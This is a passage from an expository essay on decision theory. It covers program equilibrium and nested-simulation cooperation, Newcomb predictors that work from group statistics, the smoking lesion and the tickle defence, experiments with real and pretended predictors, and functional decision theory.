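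Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat, and the comparison is exact here. If you always defect against a tit-for-tat player, and each round has a chance δ of being followed by another, you get 5 in the first round and 2 in every later one. Weighting each round by the chance of reaching it gives an average of 5(1 − δ) + 2δ. Replacing δ with 1 − e gives the formula for defecting against Oesterheld's program. Cooperation is stable when δ is at least 2/3, so e must be at most 1/3.

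| e | Matching chance of another round | Average number of nested simulations | What a steady defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/10 | 9/10 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 1/100 | 99/100 | 99 | 2.03 |

Lowering e makes defection less tempting but takes more computing, since the chain contains (1 − e)/e simulations on average. In his interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Daniel Filan calls this back-and-forth a little wasteful. Oesterheld agrees but suggests a compiler could recognise the pattern and work out the result without running the whole chain.

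You can turn other strategies for repeated games into programs in the same way. The program plays the strategy's opening move with probability e. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and responds to the simulated move as the strategy would respond to the opponent's last move. This works only for strategies that depend on nothing but that last move, which excludes, for example, repeating your own previous move after the opponent cooperates and switching after he defects.

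The program cooperates with any program that cooperates unconditionally, although defecting would earn it 5 instead of 3. Filan finds this sad. Oesterheld is less sure, because the unconditional cooperator might be part of a test. Its author might have chosen at random between submitting it and submitting a second program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first. If you meet the unconditional cooperator, you may be inside a simulation run by the second program, in which case defecting would make the second program defect against you.

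Oesterheld's program can cooperate with an opponent however that opponent's code is written, while the older program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Oesterheld's program also cooperates with FairBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

### Simulating the whole game together

In Oesterheld's scheme, each program runs its own simulations and sees only one move. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) instead give the players a device that simulates their whole interaction and shows them all the result before they move.

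A single simulation wouldn't help players cooperate. Players who have seen the simulation know that they are real and that nobody will respond to what they do, so they defect. The simulated players can foresee this defection, so they can't encourage cooperation by cooperating themselves. Kovařík and colleagues therefore put a copy of the device inside the simulation.

The device starts a simulation with probability p; otherwise, the players must move at once. Simulated players have the same device, with the same p. When a simulation ends, the players outside it see every move made in it and in the simulations nested within it, then choose their own moves. Players can't tell whether they are in a simulation, and only the real players' moves affect the payoffs. Simulated players care about those payoffs, not about what happens in their own simulation.

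Kovařík and colleagues prove that any set of strategies has the same expected payoffs in this game as in a repeated game that continues after each round with probability p. Their proof compares both games with a repeated game in which only the last round counts toward the payoffs.

An ordinary repeated game reaches its fourth round with probability p³. If you scale the total payoff so that the weights of all the rounds add up to 1, the fourth round has weight p³(1 − p). In the game that pays only for the last round, the fourth round counts with probability p³(1 − p), since the game must continue three times and then stop. The weight and the probability are equal for every round, so the two games have the same expected payoff.

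Nested simulation follows the same order as a repeated game. The innermost players move first, having seen no earlier rounds. The players one level out move next, having seen one round, and the real players move last, having seen all the earlier rounds. Only the real players' moves count, as in the repeated game where only the last round counts.

The equivalence also holds for a player who doesn't know whether he is real. Suppose you have just seen four nested simulations. You can't tell how many more simulations you are inside, but the probability that you are n levels below the real game is pⁿ(1 − p). You are therefore real with probability 1 − p, and one level below the real game with probability p(1 − p).

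Now suppose that your opponent plays tit-for-tat and that you are wondering whether to defect just this once. If you are real, you gain 2. If you are one level down, the real opponent copies your defection and you lose 3. At any deeper level, your defection makes no difference to the real game, provided you would return to cooperation afterwards, because the opponent looks only at the move just before his own. Defecting doesn't pay when

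3p(1 − p) ≥ 2(1 − p)

that is, when p is at least 2/3, the same threshold as before.

This reasoning is entirely causal, since your reason to cooperate is that your real opponent may see what you do. Kovařík and colleagues point out that it therefore doesn't depend on any disputed answer to Newcomb's problem. By contrast, you generally have to accept one-boxing to argue that you should cooperate because a similar opponent will probably choose as you do.

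The assumption that players can't tell whether they are in a simulation is easy to satisfy in some settings and hard in others. Kovařík and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob each authorising Cecile to donate up to $100,000 to charity on their behalf. Each submits a program that reads a list of earlier donations and outputs a new one, and Cecile runs the nested simulations. The programs receive only numbers, so their input doesn't reveal which donation is real. If the programs instead had to log in to their owners' bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

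### What the folk theorem lets in

The best-known result about repeated games is the folk theorem. According to the folk theorem, if the next round is likely enough, some equilibrium of the repeated game yields any given combination of average payoffs that the players could achieve together and that gives each player more than the others can limit him to. Because the two games are equivalent, the same is true of the game with nested simulation if p is high enough.

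In the prisoner's dilemma above, the other player can't hold you below 2, because you can always defect. Mutual cooperation gives both players 3, so it qualifies. The players can sustain it by cooperating unless they have seen the other defect in a simulation, in which case they defect.

Unfair arrangements qualify too. Suppose you always cooperate, while the other player cooperates seven times in ten and otherwise defects. You average 2.1 and he averages 3.6. If he would respond to any resistance by defecting for good, you could be stuck with this, because resisting would get you only 2. Kovařík and colleagues give a similar example, in which one player must accept being exploited whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten.

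Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If the other player always defects, whatever he sees in the simulations, you can do no better than to defect too. The same is true when players submit programs. More generally, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that if two moves are in equilibrium in the original game, then two programs that ignore their input and always make those moves are in equilibrium too.

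In other games, nested simulation can even produce equilibria that are worse for the players than those of the original game. Kovařík and colleagues don't expect this to happen much in practice, because players would have to agree to use the device, and would do so only if each expected to gain. That is a good reason to expect something better than mutual defection, but it doesn't favour the fair outcome, because a player who expects 2 without the device would agree to use it even for 2.1.

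The theorem also requires that players never know they are in the last round. Suppose the device can run at most three nested simulations. Players who have seen three know they are real, so in a prisoner's dilemma they defect, and cooperation unravels from there as it does in a repeated game of known length. Some other games have cooperative equilibria even with a fixed number of rounds, and in those games a limited number of simulations can still be useful.

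### When the programs draw their own random numbers

Oesterheld's program doesn't extend easily to three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − e, each simulation usually starts two more. When e is 0.01, the chance that this process ever finishes is at most 1 in 99.

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by having each program first draw a random number that sets how many rounds to treat as past. The program then simulates all the players at each of those rounds, giving the simulated programs random numbers that place them earlier in the sequence. The simulated programs can't determine how many rounds come after them. Every simulation is at an earlier round than the program that runs it, so the process has to finish.

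If all the programs share the same random numbers, they agree about which round they are in. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the programs can then achieve essentially every outcome the folk theorem allows, with any number of players. Without shared random numbers, they can achieve less, because a program may punish a defection that didn't happen in the real game or miss one that did.

A two-player example shows the difficulty. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. Suppose player 1 submits a program that simulates player 2's program once and sends the money only if the simulation returns the $4. If player 2's program is greedy with probability g, he receives the money with probability 1 − g and keeps $2 + 4g of it on average. His expected payoff is

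(1 − g)(2 + 4g)

At g = 1/4 this is $2.25, so he does better by being greedy a quarter of the time than by always being fair, which earns him $2. The simulation and the real game use separate random draws, so he is sometimes fair when player 1 simulates him and greedy in the real game.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer have player 1 simulate twice and send the money only if both simulations are fair. Player 2's expected payoff is then

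(1 − g)²(2 + 4g) = 2 − 6g² + 4g³

which is highest at g = 0. Extra checks therefore make honesty the best policy in this game, where player 2's program doesn't need to simulate anyone.

They don't always suffice. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe three pirates who have 30 gold pieces and get ten each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, but if two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets nine. The other two can therefore hold any pirate to nine, which is less than the ten from cooperating, so the folk theorem allows the cooperative split. Programs with shared random numbers can sustain it.

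Programs that can only simulate each other, and that draw their own random numbers, can't deter every defection. A pirate can defect only when his program has drawn a late round. To deter him, each of the others must be in a later round at least three times in four, or they will miss the defection too often. But they could then defect in those later rounds themselves, so to deter them he would have to be in an even later round just as often. This can't go on forever, because each program draws a finite number, so beyond some round its chance of drawing a later one falls below three in four.

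Nested simulation amounts to a repeated game only under certain conditions. The joint device meets them by giving every program the same history. When programs simulate each other separately, each has its own history, which in some games rules out outcomes that a real repeated game would allow.

### "Logical time"

Abram Demski makes a much broader claim in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018). When you consider moving your bishop in chess, you may imagine the rest of the game, see that you would lose, and make another move instead. Your real move depends on the imagined game, so Demski says the real game comes later in "logical time", although the imagined one never took place.

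Demski thinks that people and programs forecast what will happen in a game by looking at similar but simpler ones, including the same game with players who have had less time to think. Those games serve as the earlier rounds. On this view, players who understand their position could play tit-for-tat in a prisoner's dilemma they face only once. He presents logical time as an aid to intuition, asks readers not to take it too seriously and isn't interested in defining it formally.

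The claim is literally true of nested simulation with a joint device. The earlier games are exact copies of the present one, and both players see all of them. Each simulated player also knows, and cares, that his move may influence the real one.

Demski's simpler games needn't be like this. One commenter on his post objected that players may have no incentive, or no ability, to use the same imagined history. If you imagine that your opponent's earlier self defected and he imagines that it cooperated, the two of you have no common record to respond to when you play tit-for-tat. Also, if you use a smaller game only as evidence, a player who defects in it needn't suffer for it in the larger one, so the threat that supports cooperation in a repeated game may be missing.

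Another commenter asked why players couldn't learn how to play a single game by playing it many times without remembering earlier rounds. Demski replied that the learning itself carries information from one round to the next, so a player can still use one round to influence later ones. In a game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, a player using a learning method could keep going straight because this teaches the other player to swerve. Demski's reply shows how hard it is to learn from a series of games without treating it as a series, but it doesn't show that a player who faces a game once is already in such a series.

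Demski sees the folk theorem as a difficulty, because it allows almost any outcome in repeated play, including nearly constant defection. So even if every game is repeated in his sense, you can't infer from that how to play.

### A predictor with nothing at stake

The usual Newcomb predictor doesn't need a chain of simulations, since it simulates a player who doesn't simulate it. Suppose the player is a program, and the predictor fills the opaque box outright with probability e and otherwise does whatever a simulation of the player indicates. A program that one-boxes gets M. A program that two-boxes gets eM + K on average. One-boxing is better when

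(1 − e)M > K

so the predictor has to run the simulation only slightly more than one time in a thousand. This is the threshold for one-boxing against a last-choice predictor, with the chance of a simulation in place of the chance of another round. If you are choosing which program to submit, CDT recommends one that one-boxes, because your choice of program affects what the simulation does.

The bad equilibria of the folk theorem don't arise here. They depend on what each player expects the other to do in response, but this predictor follows a fixed rule and can't threaten or bargain, so you only have to find the best reply to that rule.

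They return if the predictor has a stake in the outcome. In the version that Sobel would count as a prisoner's dilemma, the predictor pays the million itself and values your one-boxing at more than a million. Suppose you and such a predictor share a device for joint simulation. The folk theorem then implies an equilibrium in which you always one-box and the predictor fills the box only one time in 500. You average $2,000, which is more than the $1,000 you would get by taking both boxes with the opaque one empty.

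The two kinds of simulation also differ in what the players know. In the joint game, each player has seen a certain number of simulations, and only one game in the chain follows exactly that many. Most theories of self-locating belief therefore give the same probability that he is real. In Newcomb's problem, the real participant and the simulated one have the same evidence, so these theories can give different probabilities. The predictor could not remove this difference by showing the participant the simulation, because that would in effect make the opaque box transparent.

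Nesting is more useful to a predictor when both boxes are transparent, because it then has to decide what to show the simulated player. It can use the same rule for every player, real or simulated. With probability e it fills the player's box, and otherwise it simulates another player and decides whether to fill the box based on what he does. This turns the single game into a series of rounds against a last-choice predictor, in which only the last round pays.

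When e is 0.01, a player who takes one box whenever he sees a million always gets the million, because every box in the chain is full. A player who always takes both boxes averages $11,000. The "rebel", who takes both boxes when he sees a million and one when he doesn't, no longer beats the predictor every time. His choices alternate along the chain, so the real box is full about half the time and he averages about $503,000.

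A small chance e of stopping also lets a predictor finish its prediction when the player simulates it, but doesn't make the prediction reliable. Suppose the box's contents are hidden, and the player's program runs the predictor's program and then does the opposite of the forecast it gets. The chain of simulations ends, and the predictor fills the box with probability 1/(2 − e), slightly more than half. The player's run of the predictor uses different random numbers from the real run, so the two forecasts can differ, and the predictor is right about half the time.

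## Predicting from statistics about people like you

Nobody can yet simulate a person, but anyone with enough money could sort people into groups and count how often each group takes one box. A category predictor does this and then forecasts your choice from your group's record. Neal thinks someone could build one with present technology, and he offers it as an answer to Bermúdez's challenge to describe a Newcomb problem in full. Whether this answer succeeds depends mainly on what you know about your group and yourself.

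### How a category predictor works

Groups of people differ on average in almost everything, so they probably differ in how often they one-box. But a broad group will usually contain plenty of both one-boxers and two-boxers. The predictor can get more uniform groups by combining attributes. Neal's example uses four yes-or-no attributes, which make 16 groups: being born in North America, never having taken a philosophy course, being under 180 cm tall, and having a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. An attribute can help the predictor without influencing the choice. Height probably has little influence, but a short person is more likely to be a woman, and women may choose differently from men.

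The predictor needs to know how large each group is and how often its members one-box. It can find the sizes by sampling the population. The rates are harder to find, because people may not do in a real Newcomb problem what they say they would do in an imaginary one. Neal's predictor therefore has to deceive a sample of people. It tells them that they face a predictor with accuracy R, backs this up with fake evidence, such as bribed witnesses, and watches what they choose. If their choices show that it couldn't achieve R with these groups, it starts again with new people and a lower figure. Neal expects it to arrive eventually at an accuracy it can achieve with people who believe in that accuracy, and from then on it can tell participants the truth.

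With twenty attributes there would be more than a million groups, and the predictor would have to watch hundreds of millions of people to get a good estimate of the one-boxing rate in each. Neal suggests a statistical model in which the attributes and the choice affect each other only in pairs, which needs 231 numbers instead of about two million. The predictor can then group together everyone whom the model gives, say, a 10 to 20 per cent chance of one-boxing, and measure the real rate in that group with a fresh sample. This makes the predictor's forecasts sound even if the model is only roughly right.

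Finally, the predictor has to turn these rates into forecasts. Suppose there are only two groups. The larger contains 80 per cent of the population, and 5 per cent of its members one-box. The smaller contains the other 20 per cent, and 55 per cent of its members one-box. Among 1,000 people there are then:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 40 | 110 | 150 |
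| Two-boxers | 760 | 90 | 850 |

The obvious rule is to predict that each person will do what most of their group does, which means two-boxing for the larger group and one-boxing for the smaller. This rule correctly predicts the choices of 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73.3 per cent) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89.4 per cent).

To be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, the predictor has to randomise. It still forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group, but now also for a randomly chosen 13.9 per cent of the larger group. This adds five or six correct forecasts for one-boxers and 106 wrong ones for two-boxers, bringing both accuracies to 77.0 per cent. No other way of randomising gives a higher equal accuracy with these groups.

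In general, let w be a group's share of the population, q the share of its members who one-box, and p the probability with which the predictor forecasts one-boxing for a member. Adding up over all groups,

accuracy for one-boxers = Σwqp / Σwq

accuracy for two-boxers = Σw(1 − q)(1 − p) / Σw(1 − q)

and the predictor chooses the p for each group so that both equal R.

Randomising to equalise the predictor's accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers lowers its overall accuracy from 87 per cent to 77 per cent. Forecasting two-boxing for everybody would be more accurate, at 85 per cent. EDT recommends one-boxing even without equal accuracies, since the unequal ones average 81 per cent, well above its threshold.

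The predictor may even have to forecast a choice that most members of a group don't make. Suppose that one person in ten belongs to a group in which 40 per cent one-box, and everyone outside it takes both boxes. The highest accuracy the predictor can reach equally for one-boxers and two-boxers is 94.1 per cent. All the one-boxers are in the small group, so to reach that accuracy the predictor must forecast one-boxing for 94.1 per cent of its members, even though 60 per cent of them take both boxes.

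Fairly weak differences between groups would be enough to create a Newcomb problem. According to *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, about 31 per cent of philosophers in a 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards one-boxing and about 40 per cent two-boxing, while 74 per cent of the 652 Scientific American readers who sent in their opinion in 1974 were one-boxers. If half of a population were such readers and half were philosophers who had a view, a predictor that knew only which group each person belonged to could predict one-boxers and two-boxers with equal accuracy, about 65 per cent. This is a rough guide, since the readers chose to write in and none of them stood to win a million dollars.

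### When your choice is no further evidence

Suppose you know you belong to the larger group in the example, and that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for a random 13.9 per cent of its members. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.139, whichever choice you make. Once you know your group and the forecasting rule, your choice gives you no further evidence about the prediction. The same is true if you remember your last choice and face a last-choice predictor. EDT values one-boxing at $139,000 and two-boxing at $140,000, so it recommends two-boxing, as CDT does.

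Now suppose that you know the rule but not your group. This would be far-fetched if the predictor sorted people by age or height, but not if it used brain volume or gene variants. Before you choose, you have a 20 per cent chance of being in the smaller group. If you one-box, you are one of the 150 one-boxers in the table, 110 of whom are in the smaller group, so the chance rises to 73.3 per cent. Since the box is always full for that group, and full 13.9 per cent of the time for the other, the probability that you find the million is

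0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770

If you take both boxes, the chance that you are in the smaller group falls to 90 in 850, and the same calculation gives a probability of 0.230 that the box is full. The prediction is right with probability 0.770 either way. Under EDT, one-boxing is therefore worth about $770,000 and two-boxing about $231,000, and you are facing a genuine Newcomb problem.

You may also not know the sizes, the rates or the forecasting rule. This doesn't matter, because for any values that give the predictor accuracy R, the calculation gives R for you too.

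### Knowing your group but not how it chooses

People usually know whether they are tall or have studied philosophy, but they are much less likely to know how often tall people one-box. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Neal quotes, at first thought it obvious that almost everyone would take both boxes, and later admitted he was wrong.

If you don't know how people in your group usually choose, your own choice is evidence about their habits. Taking one box is evidence that they generally do the same, and therefore that the predictor forecast one-boxing for you.

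Neal works out how strong this evidence is. At first, you consider every rate of one-boxing from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely for each group. Then you learn that the predictor's accuracy is 0.7, which rules out all the cases where the groups are too alike to allow it. Finally, you take your own choice into account. With two groups, your probability that the prediction is right depends on their sizes as follows.

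| Sizes of the groups | You are in the larger | You are in the smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.727 | 0.660 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.717 | 0.631 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.704 | 0.620 |

If the two groups are equal in size, the answer is exactly R, because you know the same about both and so are in the same position as someone who doesn't know which group he is in. If the groups are unequal, members of the smaller one should trust the prediction less, because the predictor can do badly with them and still maintain its average. The answer is also exactly R if you don't know the sizes and have no reason to think your group is the larger or the smaller. Neal's example is people who have high blood pressure, play tennis and read the *Iliad* at school, a group whose size few of us know even roughly.

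Opinions about particular groups can upset this much more than the groups' sizes do. Neal considers someone in the smaller group of an 80–20 split who expects both groups to favour two boxes, the larger one more strongly. The predictor must be predicting that some people will take one box, and this person has reason to think those people are in his own group. So for him, the prediction is right with probability 0.769 if he takes one box but only 0.287 if he takes both.

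This violates Neal's condition that nothing you know may change the chance that the prediction is right, given your choice. But EDT and CDT still recommend different choices, because a weak correlation is enough for that when M is a thousand times K. The probability of a full box is 0.769 if he one-boxes and 0.713 if he doesn't. That difference is worth about $56,000, and the transparent box holds only $1,000.

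You also know many things about yourself that the predictor doesn't. You may have had an unusual religious upbringing, or have just thought of a clever new argument for taking both boxes that you doubt any statistics could have foreseen. In one of Neal's examples, the predictor uses two equal groups and has an accuracy of 0.7, but you also have a trait that it ignores. If 20 per cent of people share the trait, you should think the prediction about you has only a 0.562 probability of being right. For people without the trait, the probability is about 0.735. The predictor can reduce such doubts by keeping its groups secret, or by making them so narrow that your unusual traits may be common in your group.

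Neal accepts that only an experiment could show whether real participants would satisfy his condition. His assumption of symmetrical ignorance is an idealisation, since most people will have a hunch about how some groups choose. But to meet Bermúdez's challenge, the probabilities only have to make EDT and CDT recommend different choices. They needn't be close to R.

### The contestant who studies philosophy

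Viger and colleagues introduce Newcomb's problem with a game show on which an oracle called Cassandra interviews contestants beforehand and predicts their choices correctly 99 per cent of the time. A single parent of three takes one box and wins the million, while philosophy students in the audience scoff at her for leaving $1,000 behind. The next contestant, a classmate of theirs, says that Cassandra asked her only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty, and consoles herself that she would have left with nothing if she had taken only that box.

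The story seems meant to make her look foolish, but Neal points out that she is right. She knows the only thing Cassandra went by, and she knows from her friends' scoffing how philosophy students choose. She can therefore work out that the box is empty before she decides, and EDT would tell her to take both boxes too. (Real philosophers would be harder to predict, judging by the survey.)

Neal then changes the story so that she was a military intelligence officer until recently, has only just started her studies, and has never heard what her fellow students think of the problem. If she regards herself as a typical philosophy student, her own choice is now evidence of how the others choose, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But she may think her old career has made her unlike them. In that case the 99 per cent needn't apply to her, because Cassandra could be right about 99 per cent of philosophy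 students without being any good at predicting former intelligence officers.

Viger and colleagues' argument for one-boxing doesn't fit their story well either. They hold that a player's psychological make-up causes both her choice and, through the predictor, what is in the box. They deny that a one-boxer who found the million would have received $1,001,000 by taking both, because someone disposed to take both would have made a different impression on the predictor. This is plausible if the predictor studies the player's character at length. But if the student had taken one box, she would presumably still have been a philosophy student, given Cassandra the same answer, and found the box empty.

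### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Philosophers have discussed screening off mostly through a medical example, the "smoking lesion". In the version from Arif Ahmed's 2014 book on EDT, which Neal quotes, Susan believes that smoking and lung cancer go together only because a lesion tends to cause both. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same is true among people without it. Susan would enjoy smoking whether or not she is going to get cancer. The question is whether she should smoke.

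As far as Neal knows, everyone agrees that she should smoke. CDT gives this answer because smoking does her no harm. EDT seems to give the wrong answer, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion and so is more likely to get cancer.

EDT's supporters usually answer with the "tickle defence". The lesion makes people smoke by giving them a desire for cigarettes, and Susan can feel whether she has this desire, the "tickle". Suppose 90 out of 100 people with the desire have the lesion. Some of the 100 smoke and others resist, but if the lesion acts only through the desire, 90 per cent of each group have the lesion. So the desire is bad news for Susan, but once she has noticed it, smoking is no further bad news, and EDT recommends smoking. Ellery Eells, in a 1982 book that Neal discusses, and Ahmed both defend the general point that if a common cause affects your choice only through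 your beliefs and desires, and you are aware of them, EDT recommends the act that seems right.

Neal suspects that the defence is too clever. People say that Susan should smoke as soon as they hear that smoking is harmless, without asking whether she can detect a desire, so they are probably reasoning about causes. They may be, but how people reach the answer doesn't stop EDT from reaching it too. Ahmed concludes instead that if Susan can feel the tickle, her case isn't a true Newcomb problem and can't be used to decide between the theories. Neal finds this lesson more useful.

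With a category predictor, an early leaning towards taking one box or both could serve as the tickle. If people's groups influence their choices only through this leaning, then once you have noticed your own leaning, your final choice is no longer evidence about your group.

### Could a common cause work through the decision rule?

The tickle defence doesn't work if the lesion affects how people decide but not what they want. For example, people with the lesion might tend to follow CDT, while people without it tend to follow EDT. Everyone would then want to smoke, but mainly those with the lesion would do it.

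Ahmed calls this absurd. A lesion that causes smoking must also cause it in people who have never heard that smoking is a sign of anything. Those people would make the same choice under EDT as under CDT, so the lesion can't be making them smoke by changing which of the two they follow.

Neal accepts this for Ahmed's version but describes another in which nobody is ignorant. People once believed that smoking was correlated with cancer but didn't cause it, though at the time there was no correlation. Everyone wanted to smoke, but only some did. Researchers later found that the correlation had become real, but a trial that randomly assigned people to smoke or not showed that smoking was harmless. Everyone now knows this, and interviews reveal no difference between the beliefs and desires of smokers and non-smokers. The only explanation left seems to be that the lesion affects which decision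 rule people use. Neal admits that this is implausible, but says it is not much more so than the usual story.

Eells raises a different objection, that rational people will all use the correct rule whether or not they have the lesion, so the lesion can influence only their beliefs and desires. Neal answers that this would require none of them to be mistaken about decision theory. After fifty-seven years of debate about Newcomb's problem, many careful people on one side or the other must be mistaken. Neal also notes that Ahmed, writing about the prisoner's dilemma, allows a common cause to act through the way people deliberate.

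Neal's argument is the stronger one in this dispute. Everyone in Newcomb's problem wants the money and knows the set-up, so people who choose differently must be using different rules or applying them differently. The tickle defence could be extended to cover rules, though. A woman who is certain that she follows EDT already knows that she probably lacks the lesion, and smoking wouldn't change that probability. Neal's argument works best for someone who hasn't settled on a rule and learns which one she uses from what she does.

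### A predictor that reads a gene

A gene could link the prediction to the choice in the same way. Neal retells a story by the philosopher John Pollock in which the predictor bases its prediction on a gene with two variants, one common among one-boxers and the other among two-boxers. Before choosing, you can pay $500 for a test that reveals which variant you have. The result would reveal what is in the boxes, so you should take both either way. Pollock concludes that you should save the $500 and take both boxes without the test.

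Ahmed rejects the last step. Before the test, your choice is a sign of what is in the box, but afterwards it isn't, so he regards the two situations as different problems that can have different answers. Neal sides with Pollock.

Whether EDT recommends the test depends on whether choosing to take it is evidence about which gene variant you have. Suppose that R is 0.9, the variants are equally common, and wanting the test is not evidence of either. Paying for the test and then taking both boxes averages $500,500, whereas EDT values one-boxing without the test at $900,000, so EDT would recommend refusing the test even if it were free. But if nine in ten of the people who choose to be tested have the one-boxing variant, paying for the test and taking both boxes averages $900,500, and EDT recommends the test. Neal says EDT would seem to advise a smoker to pay for a similar test for the lesion,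 and he calls this clearly irrational. He is right about the advice only if people who pay for such tests are less likely than average to have the lesion.

Pollock also suggests that the gene influences only people's first intuitions, and that those who think the problem through take both boxes and average $501,000. Neal replies that such people aren't facing Newcomb's problem, because they no longer believe that taking both boxes probably means leaving with $1,000.

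### Experiments with pretended and real predictors

In the best-known experiment with a category predictor, the predictor was fictional. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, asked 40 people several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas and then gave them a final chance to earn points. One box held 20 points and the other held either 250 or nothing. They told the participants that a program recently developed at MIT had analysed their earlier answers and predicted their preference. They also said that, so far, 92 per cent of those who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17 per cent of those who took both. On these figures, EDT values one-boxing at 230 points and two-boxing at 62.5. Of the participants, 65 per cent took one box and 35 per cent took both.

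Neal gives several reasons why this was not a genuine Newcomb problem. The program did not exist, although the participants seem to have believed it did. They were playing for about a dollar, so they may have cared about things other than money. The session took about 40 minutes, which left little time for thought. It is also unclear whether participants believed the program's success rate applied to them in particular. The claimed accuracy also differed between one-boxers and two-boxers, but Neal considers that minor. Ahmed adds that participants may have thought the program detected their first inclinations. They would then have had a tickle, and EDT would have recommended both boxes. Neal sees little reason to think they believed this.

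Real prediction might have been possible. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. They picked the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse with new people.

Shafir and Tversky explained the one-boxing as "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as though they could influence something even though they don't believe they can. They had seen a similar pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, where some people defected when they knew the other player's move, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't.

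How experimenters present the problem seems to matter a great deal. In the first study in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, 84 of 99 people one-boxed when nothing explained how the predictor worked. In the second, 61 of 92 two-boxed after reading that a machine had collected information about them before the show. The second study also checked people's understanding by asking about all four possible outcomes, while the first asked only about the two in which the predictor is right. According to the paper, these questions probably mattered more than the machine, so the results may not show that people two-box once they understand that the predictor relies on ordinary evidence. Both studies used imaginary money and excluded about 70 per cent of participants, mostly for failing such checks.

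Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, used real money but no real predictor. Participants could take a box containing either $3 or nothing, or take both that box and a guaranteed $1. In one of their studies, 45 per cent took one box when they heard that an AI had predicted their choice, and 15 per cent did when they heard that a random generator had filled the box. They conclude that the AI moves people towards evidential reasoning.

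The participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy suggest that many one-boxers had a reason other than EDT for their choice. With $3 and $1 at stake, EDT recommends taking one box only if the predictor is right more than two thirds of the time. Participants were not told how accurate the AI was, and on average they guessed about 62 per cent, at which EDT recommends taking both boxes. One-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates. Some one-boxers may still have been following EDT with a higher figure in mind.

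Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015), in *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, made real predictions from how people moved a computer mouse while they heard the task explained and while they decided. They could predict the decision with 73 per cent accuracy before it was made, which is more than enough for a Newcomb problem with the usual sums. But someone listening to the explanation may already be weighing the options, so his deliberation could influence the forecast. He may also notice, as a tickle, the leaning that his mouse movements reveal.

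In *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, Slezak (2013) thinks that common-cause examples have distracted philosophers from the problem's defining feature, the peculiar link between your choice and a box whose contents are already settled. He proposes an experiment to reproduce this link. As Neal describes it, the predictor would read electrical signals in the brain that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. Neal calls it ridiculous to leave less than half a second between the prediction and the choice.

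## Should the choice depend on how the prediction is made?

Suppose you know that the predictor's accuracy is 0.9 for both one-boxers and two-boxers. Learning how it makes its predictions may still change whether you take one box or two if you follow CDT or FDT, but usually won't if you follow EDT.

| How the predictor reaches R = 0.9 | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group statistics, and you can't work out the forecast | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes |
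| Group statistics, and you know your group and the forecasting rule | Two boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| A proof from a description of your decision procedure | One box | Two boxes | One box |
| A simulation that you are sure has no experience | One box | Two boxes | One box |
| A simulation that you might be | One box | One box | One box |

EDT recommends two boxes only if you can work out the chance of a full box before you choose. CDT recommends one box only if you might be the predictor's simulation of you. FDT recommends one box if the prediction depends on your decision procedure, and two if it is based on something only correlated with your choice, such as your height.

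### What depends on your decision procedure

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat a decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes beliefs and goals and returns an act. They say that the behaviour of two physical systems "subjunctively depends" on the same function when both compute it. Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if their designs differ and neither affects the other. It makes no sense to imagine the sum coming out differently on only one of two working calculators.

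A follower of FDT treats her decision and an accurate model of it like the two calculators. When she imagines taking both boxes, she also imagines that the model takes both and that the opaque box is therefore probably empty. When she imagines smoking in the smoking lesion case, she keeps her estimate of her cancer risk the same, because the lesion doesn't compute anything about her decision. She therefore takes one box and smokes, a combination that neither CDT nor simple EDT recommends.

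The predictor's model can be a simulation, an idea in somebody's head or notes on scratch paper. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if the model is imperfect, the prediction still depends on the agent's decision, but less strongly. This dependence doesn't require the model to have experiences, so an FDT follower needn't ask whether she might be the simulation.

They also offer a test that a causal decision theorist can accept. Suppose you follow CDT and can bind yourself in advance, either to one-box before the predictor makes its forecast or to refrain from smoking before any cancer develops. You would bind yourself to one-box, because that makes the million more likely, but binding yourself not to smoke would gain you nothing. The two problems must therefore differ in some way that matters to the decision. If the predictor relies on height and birthplace, binding yourself to one-box is also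 useless, because it changes neither, so this version of Newcomb's problem belongs with the smoking lesion case.

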